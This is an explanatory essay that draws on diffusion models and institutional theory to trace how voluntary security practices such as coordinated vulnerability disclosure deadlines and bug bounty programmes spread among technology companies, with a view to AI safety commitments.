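# How voluntary security and transparency practices spread among technology companies, and what that suggests for AI safety

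## Five security practices and two theories of how practices spread

Since the 1990s, competing technology companies have adopted practices that protect their users and that no law initially required. They set rules for outsiders who find flaws in their software, pay for those findings, publish figures on government demands for user data, and encrypt web traffic and private messages. Usually a few firms started, and their rivals either followed months or years later or refused. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI systems have made voluntary safety commitments, and the history of the older practices can help us judge whether those commitments will spread and last.

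Researchers explain a record like this in two main ways. Some model how quickly a new practice spreads through a population. Others study the pressures that make organisations in the same field adopt similar practices, whether or not those practices benefit them.

### What the companies do, and who can check

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and the details become public after an agreed time. The vendor has to spend engineering hours and can no longer keep it quiet, while users get a fix before most attackers learn of the flaw. Finders know what they reported and when, so they can tell whether the vendor kept the agreement, but the public learns only of the cases that somebody publishes.

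A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The company must fund the rewards and also needs staff to sort good reports from worthless ones. Users get safer products, and the outsiders earn an income. Anyone can read the terms of the offer, but only the company knows how many reports it turned away and why.

A transparency report is a company's regular publication of figures on government demands for user data or content removal. Companies later added figures on their own content moderation. Reid, Ringel and Pendleton (2024), in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, found 88 companies worldwide that had issued a report with data for 2021. Producing the reports takes some legal and clerical work and occasionally leads to a quarrel with a government. Users, journalists and legislators benefit, though they can seldom check the figures because most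 of the underlying demands stay secret.

HTTPS encrypts web traffic between a browser and a site. A company makes it the default by turning it on for every user automatically. The site's owner needs a certificate, some computing power and, on an old site, extensive repairs. The encryption protects visitors from eavesdroppers on the network. Anyone can check whether a site uses HTTPS in a few seconds by opening it and looking at the address.

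End-to-end encryption goes further because only the sender and recipient can decrypt the content, so even the service provider cannot read it. The provider loses data it could use for advertising and moderation, and it may face government demands for access. Specialists can examine the app for weaknesses, but ordinary users have to trust them or the company.

### Diffusion and the Bass model

The American sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the study of diffusion with a book first published in 1962. He sorted people by how early they take up a new idea. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation*, a teaching summary, gives his shares: innovators make up the first 2.5 percent, early adopters the next 13.5, the early majority 34, the late majority another 34, and laggards the last 16. In a field of forty firms, that means one innovator and about five early adopters. The percentages are a convention,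 since Rogers set them by cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from its average. The University of Wisconsin Extension's summary of Rogers notes that people can fall into different categories for different innovations, so a firm that leads on encryption may well trail on bounties.

The total number of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few adopt at first, then more in each period, until few non-adopters remain and the curve flattens. According to *Diffusion of Innovations*, the curve takes off at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, when enough people have adopted for others to hear about it from their peers. The think tank New America observed a similar pattern among technology companies. Its *Getting Internet Companies To Do The Right Thing* traces three practices, including default encryption of traffic and transparency reports, from when no company had them to when almost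 all the major ones did.

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned the S-curve into an equation that forecasters still use. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, give a version in yearly steps, which one can write as

new adopters in a year = (p + qF)(1 − F)N

Here N is the number of firms that will eventually adopt, and F is the share of them that had adopted by the end of the previous year, so (1 − F)N is the number yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that one of these remaining firms adopts this year for reasons unrelated to what other firms have done. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how strongly earlier adopters influence the remaining firms, and qF is the extra chance of adopting that comes from this influence. The total chance that a remaining firm adopts this year is therefore p + qF.

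Suppose there are 100 firms, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At the start nobody has adopted, so F is zero and 3 firms adopt in the first year. In the second year, each remaining firm has a 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414 chance of adopting, so about 4 of the remaining 97 do. Now suppose a crisis, such as a large public breach, raises p to 0.30 in year three only.

| Year | New adopters, no crisis | Total, no crisis | New adopters, crisis in year three | Total, crisis in year three |
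|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 19.0 | 10.8 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 27.3 | 11.0 | 59.2 |

After five years about 27 firms have the practice without the crisis and about 59 with it. Of the 32 additional firms, 25 moved in the year of the crisis itself. The other seven followed in the next two years, when p had fallen back to its old value but there were many more adopters to copy. Left alone, the field would have reached 59 in year eight, so one bad year brought adoption forward by three. The ceiling stays at 100 in both cases, because Bass held N constant. (The continuous form of the model gives 33 firms after five years in the calm case, because it lets firms copy one another within the year.)

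The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for technology companies. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications and related the coefficients to the kind of innovation and the country, among other things, so one cannot simply borrow a pair of values from refrigerators. Estimating new values is also hard, because Lilien and colleagues ask for at least four observations and a field of ten or fifteen large rivals provides very little data to fit. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines how the estimates also drift. The imitation coefficient tends to shrink as researchers add later data, and the estimated ceiling often sits close to the number of adopters already counted.

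Lilien and colleagues list several simplifications in the model, and two of them matter a great deal for companies. The model assumes that everyone can come into contact with everyone else, and that a customer either adopts or does not. Neither holds among firms, because a browser maker's choice has more influence than a small retailer's, and a company can adopt half a practice. They also warn of a success bias, since past data come mostly from innovations that spread. Any history of security practices is likely to have the same bias, covering bug bounties but leaving out whatever firms tried once and dropped.

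An S-curve does not prove that firms copied one another. Suppose a practice gets cheaper every year and firms differ in what they are willing to pay, with most of them near the middle. A few will adopt early, many at about the same time, and a few late. The cumulative number of adopters will still follow an S-curve, even if no firm copied another. To distinguish imitation from falling costs, one has to know why particular firms adopted when they did, which the equation does not show.

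### Why firms in one field grow alike

The other theory comes from *The iron cage revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in an established field become more similar even as each tries to change itself. They called this tendency institutional isomorphism and traced it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from politics, from the need to appear legitimate, and from organisations a firm depends on. A browser maker is an example of the last kind because it is a gatekeeper, a company that can impose a practice on others by controlling access to users. If it displays a warning on every unencrypted page, a shop owner will move to HTTPS whatever she thinks of encryption, because she needs the visitors.

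Under mimetic pressure, a firm that is unsure what to do copies one that seems to know. Google published the first transparency report in 2010. Apple, Facebook and others released similar ones after Edward Snowden, a US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013. Reid and colleagues suggest that mimicry helped these reports spread. But the dates fit coercion just as well, because the same revelations made customers and politicians angry at the companies. Reid and colleagues themselves allow for a mixture of internal and external forces.

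Normative pressure works through the professions. Security engineers who have read the same literature, meet at the same conferences and change employers every few years bring to each new job the expectation that a vendor will answer a flaw report and not sue the person who sent it. Norms that outside groups write down seem to have less force. For example, civil-society groups support the Santa Clara Principles, a set of guidelines for reporting on content moderation, but Reid and colleagues cite a study that found "vast discrepancies" between company reports and none that fully met the principles.

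Timing can sometimes distinguish these pressures. If a gatekeeper sets a deadline, adoptions should cluster around it and include firms that had shown no interest. If firms are copying a rival, they should adopt the practice after the rival visibly does, often in the same format. If a professional norm is spreading, firms with large security teams should adopt first, and there should be no common date. Holdouts, the large companies that still lack a practice after most of their direct rivals have adopted it, are a harder test for both theories.

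A 1983 study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker supports both theories. It examined American cities that replaced political patronage with civil service rules, under which officials win posts on merit. Cities that made the change before 1915 appeared to be solving particular problems in their own administrations. Later cities adopted the rules for legitimacy, because a proper city was by then expected to have them, and a city's own characteristics no longer predicted its decision. Cities adopted the reform quickly, whatever their circumstances, when their state required it.

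Later work on the same reform makes the switch from need to legitimacy look less clear-cut. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual*, an analysis of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, found that state rules and local traits such as city size, length of terms and the share of foreign-born residents largely determined when and where reform came. This does not refute Tolbert and Zucker, because the period includes years both before and after 1915. *Civil Service Adoption in America* adds a cause that neither need nor legitimacy quite covers, the political influence of city employees who stood to gain from secure jobs. This suggests checking whether anyone inside a company stood to gain from a practice before attributing its late adoption to fashion.

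### Adoption on paper

A firm that adopts a practice for legitimacy has little reason to do more than legitimacy requires. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, introduced the idea sociologists now call decoupling, in which an organization formally adopts a practice but its daily work stays unchanged. Decoupling is easier to suspect than to measure, because measuring it requires data on what firms actually did, which are available for the American chemical industry.

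Public opinion turned against the chemical industry during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions firms had to perform, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

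King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. They combined data on plant size with emissions from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

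The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than expected for their sectors. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but in the simpler regressions members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by a statistically significant margin. When King and Lenox gave each firm or plant its own baseline to remove lasting differences between them, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test is weak because it can only detect a change in firms that joined or left during the period.

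The slower improvement may also have a more innocent explanation. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. They measured only emissions, and members may have done better on worker safety or emergency planning.

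King and Lenox attribute the failure to opportunism. A common code makes firms look alike, so a poor performer can hide behind it as long as outsiders cannot see how each firm behaves. If they are right, decoupling should be rare in default HTTPS, which any visitor can verify, and a constant risk in bug bounties and transparency reports, where the company holds the evidence. They contrast the chemical programme with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which was backed by a federal regulator that could punish firms. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The chemical industry had moved in that direction by 2002, when, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua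 study finds pollution problems*, it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### Lag, share and depth

Comparing practices requires measuring three things. One is lag, the time between adoption by the first mover (the first large company to adopt) and adoption by a given rival. Lag depends on which date one uses for adoption, since a company may announce a feature a year or more before most of its users have it.

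The share of firms that have adopted a practice, F in the Bass model, depends on whether one weights firms by size. In 1990, members of Responsible Care were about a tenth of the chemical firms in King and Lenox's sample but owned roughly a third of the facilities. The difference can be larger among technology companies, because a few firms may serve most users.

Depth is how much of the practice a firm has put in place. A site may encrypt its login page or every page, a bounty may cover one product or all of them, and a messaging service may offer end-to-end encryption as an option that few people find or as the default. Depth can also shrink after adoption, when a company narrows a programme or lets its reports fall years behind. Counting adopters would not reveal this.

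## 1993–2014: rules for reporting software flaws

The first written rules for reporting software flaws came from the people who found the flaws, not from the companies. From 1993 many finders used Bugtraq, a public mailing list, and some practised full disclosure, which meant giving every detail of a flaw to everyone at once. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, then a security strategist at the company, explained that they did this to make vendors release fixes faster. Most vendors preferred what they called responsible disclosure, in which the finder told only the vendor until a fix was out, and the vendor decided when to release it.

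People who reported flaws privately to a vendor also took a risk. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher, recalls in Duo's *Uprising in the Valley* that companies began to sue, and that someone who sent an unrequested report had no lawyer to turn to.

### Two rules from 2000

In June 2000 the hacker rain forest puppy proposed a written rule to Bugtraq readers in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). Vendors had been complaining that they never had a chance to respond, or that an unwritten standard entitled them to some number of days' notice. The second version, copied in ILIAS's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, appeared that October and drew on more than 400 suggestions. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report and then required it to update the finder at least every five working days. If the vendor stopped responding, the finder could publish. The policy set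 no deadline for the fix, so a vendor that stayed in touch could expect whatever time it reasonably needed. The finder could expect public credit but not money, because a request for payment might look like extortion.

According to the University of Fribourg, RFPolicy was the first attempt to formalise how software flaws are disclosed to vendors. The policy let people who found flaws decide how much technical detail to publish, including working attack code.

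CERT/CC, a government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports to vendors, adopted a stricter rule that same October. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Under RFPolicy, a vendor could delay publication by answering messages about the flaw, but CERT/CC's deadline applied even to vendors that replied. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, reported the rule as a threat to software companies. The rule was milder in practice, since CERT/CC could negotiate another date and, according to Government Technology, still refused to publish attack code.

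CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline. CERT/CC considers this tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also rejects indefinite secrecy because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible publication feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

Microsoft proposed replacing the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated disclosure" in July 2010. The proposal followed several weeks of contentious cases, according to *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Prince, 2010). "Responsible" was a loaded word because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Under Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), a finder can report a flaw directly to the vendor or through a coordinator such as CERT/CC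 or a private service. If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder and vendor may publish warnings and workarounds before the fix is ready.

That last provision was the main change. Microsoft told Computerworld (*Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*) that it was mostly proposing a new name. Finder and vendor were to try to agree on a timetable, but there was still no deadline if they failed. In April 2011 Microsoft published an account of how it handles reports. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Updates Vulnerability Disclosure Policies* noted that employees who found flaws in other companies' products now had to report them internally, so Microsoft was applying the procedure as a finder as well as a vendor.

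Moussouris pointed out that a draft international standard had also dropped "Responsible" from its title, leaving "Vulnerability Disclosure". The standard came out in 2014 as ISO/IEC 29147 and gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and publishing advisories. A standard like this adds to normative pressure because an engineer at a firm with no disclosure policy can point to it.

### A promise not to sue

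A procedure for reporting flaws privately is of little use if the people who find them expect to be sued. Alex Rice, who worked on security at Facebook, told Duo that around 2010 he and a colleague wanted a policy based on the principle that "it has to be safe to submit here". They wrote it with Marcia Hofmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Rice describes Facebook as one of the first major websites with a formal policy, though others already had channels for reports.

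Such a promise, known as a safe harbour, later became a standard clause. The sample policy in a white paper from the US National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2022) commits an organisation to "extend Safe Harbor" for research that follows the policy, but excludes systems the organisation does not own. The clause binds only the organisation that adopts it, so a prosecutor or another firm could still take legal action. France went further in 2016 with a law that, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, protects people who report flaws in good faith, provided they report only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

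### One day's reports, and what became of them

Project Zero, a Google team set up in 2014, looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' products. On 27 February 2026 it privately reported a flaw in Apple's system libraries to Apple, with a 90-day deadline ending on 28 May. Under a trial announced in Willis (2025), Project Zero normally publishes the vendor, the product and the dates within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. This warns companies that build on the vendor's software that a fix should be on its way.

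The vendor then has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and test it. Moussouris explained that checking whether a fix closes the hole can be quick, while checking that it breaks nothing else takes much longer. Microsoft has so many customers that a fix that failed in 1 percent of tests could affect millions of them. Apple finished the fix on 11 May, day 73, according to *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public table of its reports. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy* at the time, the details were due 30 days after the fix, on 10 June.

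On the same day in February, the team also reported three flaws to Imagination, which designs graphics chips. Imagination fixed two on day 84 and the third on day 101. A vendor that cannot fix a flaw by day 90 can ask for a grace period if it commits to a fix within 14 more days, and publication then moves to day 120. Otherwise the team publishes the details on day 90, even if the flaw has not been fixed.

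Some vendors do not fix flaws in time. Project Zero reported two flaws in Google's own Pixel phones on 17 March 2026, and Google had fixed neither by 3 November, 231 days later. If a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. Other finders have rules for vendors that never reply. CERT/CC typically counts its 45 days from the first attempt at contact. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, could publish after 15 business days without a reply, but a vendor that replied had 120 days.

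### Do deadlines help?

One argument for a disclosure deadline is that vendors often fix flaws slowly without one. Google's researchers had used coordinated disclosure without deadlines for over a decade before Project Zero, and Google Project Zero (2019) reported that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Attackers find some of the same flaws, so users are exposed while they wait for a fix.

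Vendors object that publishing a flaw's details helps many more attackers. Microsoft argued in 2010 that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public, citing ten years of experience but no figures. Project Zero replied that it usually publishes only one link in a chain of flaws, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another way in. The team also expects most fixes to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

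Economists have tried to measure both effects. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137 percent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. A later version of the paper appeared in *Information Systems Research* in 2010.

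*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed an earlier study's data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch than privately reported ones. The post suggests that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. To allow for this, it uses a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that an unpatched flaw gets a patch at a given moment. It concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch on average than publicly disclosed ones, with a gap of around 90 percent for minor flaws and 13 percent for severe ones.

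That conclusion is doubtful. The model fits poorly, and the post calls its own averaging "hand waving". More seriously, a positive coefficient in a Cox model normally means the patch comes sooner, and the average coefficient for private reporting is positive. If the post describes its coding correctly, the model agrees with the raw figures and contradicts the post's conclusion. The model therefore does not confirm the 2006 estimate.

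Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until it was published and then fell quickly, which does not fit Microsoft's warning. But when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks spiked before declining, presumably because attackers studied the patch. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. All these data predate Project Zero by several years, so they cannot show what its deadline achieved.

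### Google sets a clock for its rivals

Other organizations had set disclosure deadlines before Google did. Google (2015) cited a 90-day policy at Yahoo and a 120-day one at the Zero Day Initiative. But Google was the first large vendor to regularly apply a deadline to its direct competitors. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, Schoen (2022) counted 96 at Microsoft and 85 at Apple, together almost half. Google's leverage came from knowing about the flaws and having committed itself to a publication date; unlike a gatekeeper, it could not block either company's products.

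Project Zero soon published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed within 90 days, which caused some controversy. One complaint was that a vendor's monthly update might be due two days after the deadline. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team responded by adding the 14-day grace period and no longer letting deadlines fall on weekends or public holidays.

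Google said at the time that deadlines appeared to be working. Vendors had fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of the 73 that Google had reported and vendors had fixed since 1 October 2014. The second figure overstates the policy's success because only four and a half months had passed since 1 October, so slow fixes had little time to enter the count.

The record since then is long enough to allow a better judgment. The first row below gives Google Project Zero's own totals, and the other two are counts from the team's public tables, including *Reporting Transparency 2025*.

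| Reports | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Fixed later or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 9 (24%) | 5 (13%) |
| January to 5 August 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

Project Zero reports that 96.9 percent of the flaws in the first row were fixed under deadline, counting fixes made during the grace period. Vendors missed the deadline more often in both recent batches, though these are small. Five of the six flaws in the last row were in Google's own Pixel and Android software. The sixth was Samsung's and had passed its deadline only two days before the count.

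Project Zero has changed its rule several times. In 2020 it made publication at 90 days automatic, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. A year later it added a 30-day wait after a fix, to give users time to install it. On 13 November 2026 it removed that wait and the grace period. Details now come out on day 90 regardless, and the limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

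Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) attributes the policy to large language models. Attackers can now find the same flaws sooner and turn a patch into an attack almost at once. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over case by case. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Himanshu Anand describes reporting a flaw in an online store and learning that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks.

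According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, vendors told Project Zero that suddenly cutting the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and push vendors to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws, and that some might stop trying to meet the deadline. The schedule gives vendors time to prepare, but the objection about attackers is stronger than it was in 2015. Project Zero used to defend publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that turning a report into an attack took considerable work. If language models now do much of that work, secrecy protects users for less time, but each missed deadline also does more damage.

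The 90-day rule spread to other finders, sometimes in a looser form. The security firm modzero copied a sentence from Google's 2015 announcement into its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), which is better evidence of imitation than the date alone. MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats 90 days as a guideline, and the firm waits for the fix if the vendor keeps it informed. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI declined to set a default deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software.

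Anthropic, another AI developer, announced on 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero's announcement, that it would shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Three days is very little time to draft a policy in response to a rival's, and both companies gave the same reason for the change, the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. A shared cause therefore explains the timing at least as well as imitation does.

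## 1995–2019: bug bounty programs, from Netscape to Apple

Under the disclosure rules of 2000, someone who reported a flaw could expect credit but no money. Netscape, whose Navigator was the first widely used web browser, had already tried paying. On 10 October 1995 it offered rewards for bugs in the test version of Navigator 2.0. Newspapers had been reporting flaws in its browsers on their front pages, and according to Safari Books Online's *Implementation Flaws*, the company acted because the public had lost confidence in the product.

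*Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a sarcastic post to the cypherpunks mailing list, quotes the rules of Netscape's bug bounty program. Netscape promised $1,000 for a severe security flaw, an item from its shop for any other security flaw, and a place in a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts for other severe bugs. Netscape alone decided what was severe, and every entry became its property. By the post's calculation, all the mugs together cost about as much as one Netscape share.

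The contest was due to end when the finished browser shipped, but Netscape seems to have kept paying. In *Netscape Bug Bounty*, zen-parse (2003) passed on an email confirming that the cash was still available.

### Who started when

The Mozilla Foundation, which took over Netscape's browser project, announced its own bounty on 2 August 2004. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) set the reward at $500 for a critical flaw, with seed money from the Linux company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, recalls in Decipher's oral history *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* that the idea caused a dispute over why Mozilla should pay people who found flaws when volunteers wrote its features for free. One answer was that flaws, unlike features, already had buyers on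 the black market.

Google followed on 28 January 2010 with a bounty for security bugs in its Chrome browser. In *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (Chromium Blog, 2010), the company thanked Mozilla and copied its basic reward of $500, but offered $1,337 for especially severe or clever bugs.

| Company | Start | Terms at launch | Years after Netscape | Years after Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
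| Netscape | October 1995 | Up to $1,000, test version of one browser | 0 | – |
| Mozilla | August 2004 | $500 for a critical flaw | 9 | – |
| Google | January 2010 | $500 to $1,337, Chrome only | 15 | 0 |
| Facebook | 2011 | A small discretionary budget | 16 | 1 |
| Microsoft | June 2013 | Up to $100,000 for new attack methods, up to $11,000 for flaws in test software | 18 | 3 |
| Yahoo | 2013 | Cash, where finders had received T-shirts | 18 | 3 |
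| Apple | 2016 by invitation, 2019 open to all | Up to $200,000 | 21, then 24 | 6, then 9 |
| Amazon | By 2018 | Alexa devices | At most 23 | At most 8 |

The lags are differences between calendar years. The first three dates come from the companies' own announcements, and Microsoft's comes from a same-day report by Krebs on Security (2013). Facebook's date comes from the memory of Alex Rice, who helped launch the programme. Apple's top reward comes from PCRisk's *Microsoft Bounty Bug Program*, a weak source. *Bounties Mount for Bugs*, a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, lists Amazon among companies with public hardware bounties, so Amazon may have started earlier.

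Of these companies, only Netscape and its successor paid for bug reports in the 15 years before Google did. Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo all started programs in the three years after Google. The imitation is unusually easy to document because Google named the rival it was copying, and Rice told Duo that after Google's launch, his team at Facebook decided to start a program following one lunch with Chris Evans, who ran Chrome's security.

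### Brokers, and the companies that would not pay

People who found security flaws could already sell them, even when the product's maker paid nothing. The security firm iDefense bought flaws, reported them to the vendor and gave its own customers early warning. To recruit sellers, its staff searched mailing lists such as Bugtraq for people who had published flaws. Pedram Amini, who checked the submissions, told Decipher that some were junk but that iDefense paid for them anyway to show that it would pay.

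In 2005 the network company 3Com started a similar programme, the Zero Day Initiative. According to *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative* (Gorenc, 2020), the programme used each vulnerability it bought to update the filters that protected 3Com's customers while the vendor worked on a fix. It published one advisory in its first year and had published more than 7,500 by 2020.

Vendors received reports of these flaws for free but did not always like the arrangement. iDefense once offered a $10,000 bonus for any flaw that led Microsoft to issue a critical bulletin. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Frowns on iDefense Hacking Challenge*, Michael Sutton of iDefense dismissed the objection that such payments raised black-market prices. He said it made no sense for a vendor to expect outsiders to review its code for free.

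Apple was more hostile. Dragos Ruiu, who founded the CanSecWest security conference, recalls sending the company an advance copy of a speaker's talk on flaws in its products. Apple's lawyers sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter. Ruiu responded in 2007 with a contest in which the first person to break into a MacBook could keep it, and the Zero Day Initiative paid the first winners $10,000 for the details of their attack. Charlie Miller, who won several times, had two working attacks on Apple's Safari browser one year, but the rules let him use only one. He saw no personal benefit in reporting the other, so he kept it and won with it the following year, and Safari's users were exposed to it in the meantime.

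In 2009 Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov launched a campaign called No More Free Bugs. Miller says that many people stopped reporting flaws, but that the vendors were delighted. They had fewer fixes to make, and outsiders who judged a product by its number of patches would have thought it had become safer.

Oracle publicly rejected bug bounties in August 2015, when its chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, mocked them in a blog post and argued that the company found most of its flaws itself. Oracle soon took the post down.

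### How Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft had a practical reason not to pay for bug reports. It was receiving more than 250,000 messages a year about possible flaws, Katie Moussouris recalled in the podcast interview *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, 2024). According to CRN's *Microsoft* (2014), researchers in 2010 asked for no payment for over 90 percent of the serious flaws they reported directly to the company. In return, Microsoft credited them in its security bulletins.

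Moussouris told Duo that in 2008 an executive promised in the press that Microsoft would never pay for flaws as long as he worked there. Her account on sec.today puts the promise about three years before the 2013 launch, so the date is uncertain. Microsoft still opposed bounties in 2011, when Moussouris herself, speaking for the company, told Lemos in *Does Microsoft Need Bug Bounties?* that paying per flaw was not the best way to invest in security and that criminals would outbid any vendor. Her account suggests that she was already building the internal case for bounties by then.

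Her first argument was about cost. She estimated that, at $5,000 a flaw, Microsoft could cover Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, going back three versions of each, for less than $1.9 million. That would buy up to 380 flaws for less than the cost of creating and testing a single emergency patch. This did not persuade her managers, because Microsoft was already getting reports of the same flaws for free.

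Moussouris saw that the brokers' deadlines could help her persuade Microsoft to pay for flaws. The Zero Day Initiative gave Microsoft the flaws in its products free but published them after 120 days, so Microsoft did not control when they became public. Microsoft's security leadership agreed to start paying if Moussouris could show that more flaws were arriving through brokers with deadlines than directly from researchers. She needed at least two years of data to prove a trend.

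While she collected it, she persuaded Microsoft to launch the BlueHat Prize in 2011, which offered $200,000 for a new technique to defend software against attack. Her managers had suggested $100,000, and she replied that the company spent more than that on a single conference party. The prize did not commit Microsoft to paying for flaws, and Mike Reavey, the company's security chief, still argued in iTnews' *Microsoft still bucks bug bounty trend* that rewarding individual flaws was not a long-term strategy.

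Google, meanwhile, had begun paying for flaws found in Windows, because some attacks on Chrome also relied on them and Evans did not want to leave part of a finder's work unrewarded. Moussouris remembers him showing her a $5,000 reward for a Windows flaw, paid from Google's budget. This was embarrassing for Microsoft, but it does not seem to have caused the launch of Microsoft's own bounty program. After the launch, she used the reward to move $100,000 of Microsoft's bounty money into a shared fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, and Google then stopped paying for Windows flaws.

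By 2013 her data showed that Microsoft was learning of more Internet Explorer flaws through brokers than directly from researchers. She had also noticed that researchers held back flaws in test versions until the finished product came out, because Microsoft credited them only in bulletins and issued no bulletins for test software. On 19 June Microsoft announced a bounty program for the test versions of Internet Explorer 11 and Windows 8.1, and opened it a week later. In the first 30 days researchers reported 18 high- or medium-severity flaws in the browser, four of which let an attacker escape its sandbox. Microsoft paid less than $28,000 for them in total, or about $1,500 per flaw. It also paid its first $100,000 reward for a new attack technique, to James Forshaw. In the year to June 2023 Microsoft paid out $13.8 million in bounties.

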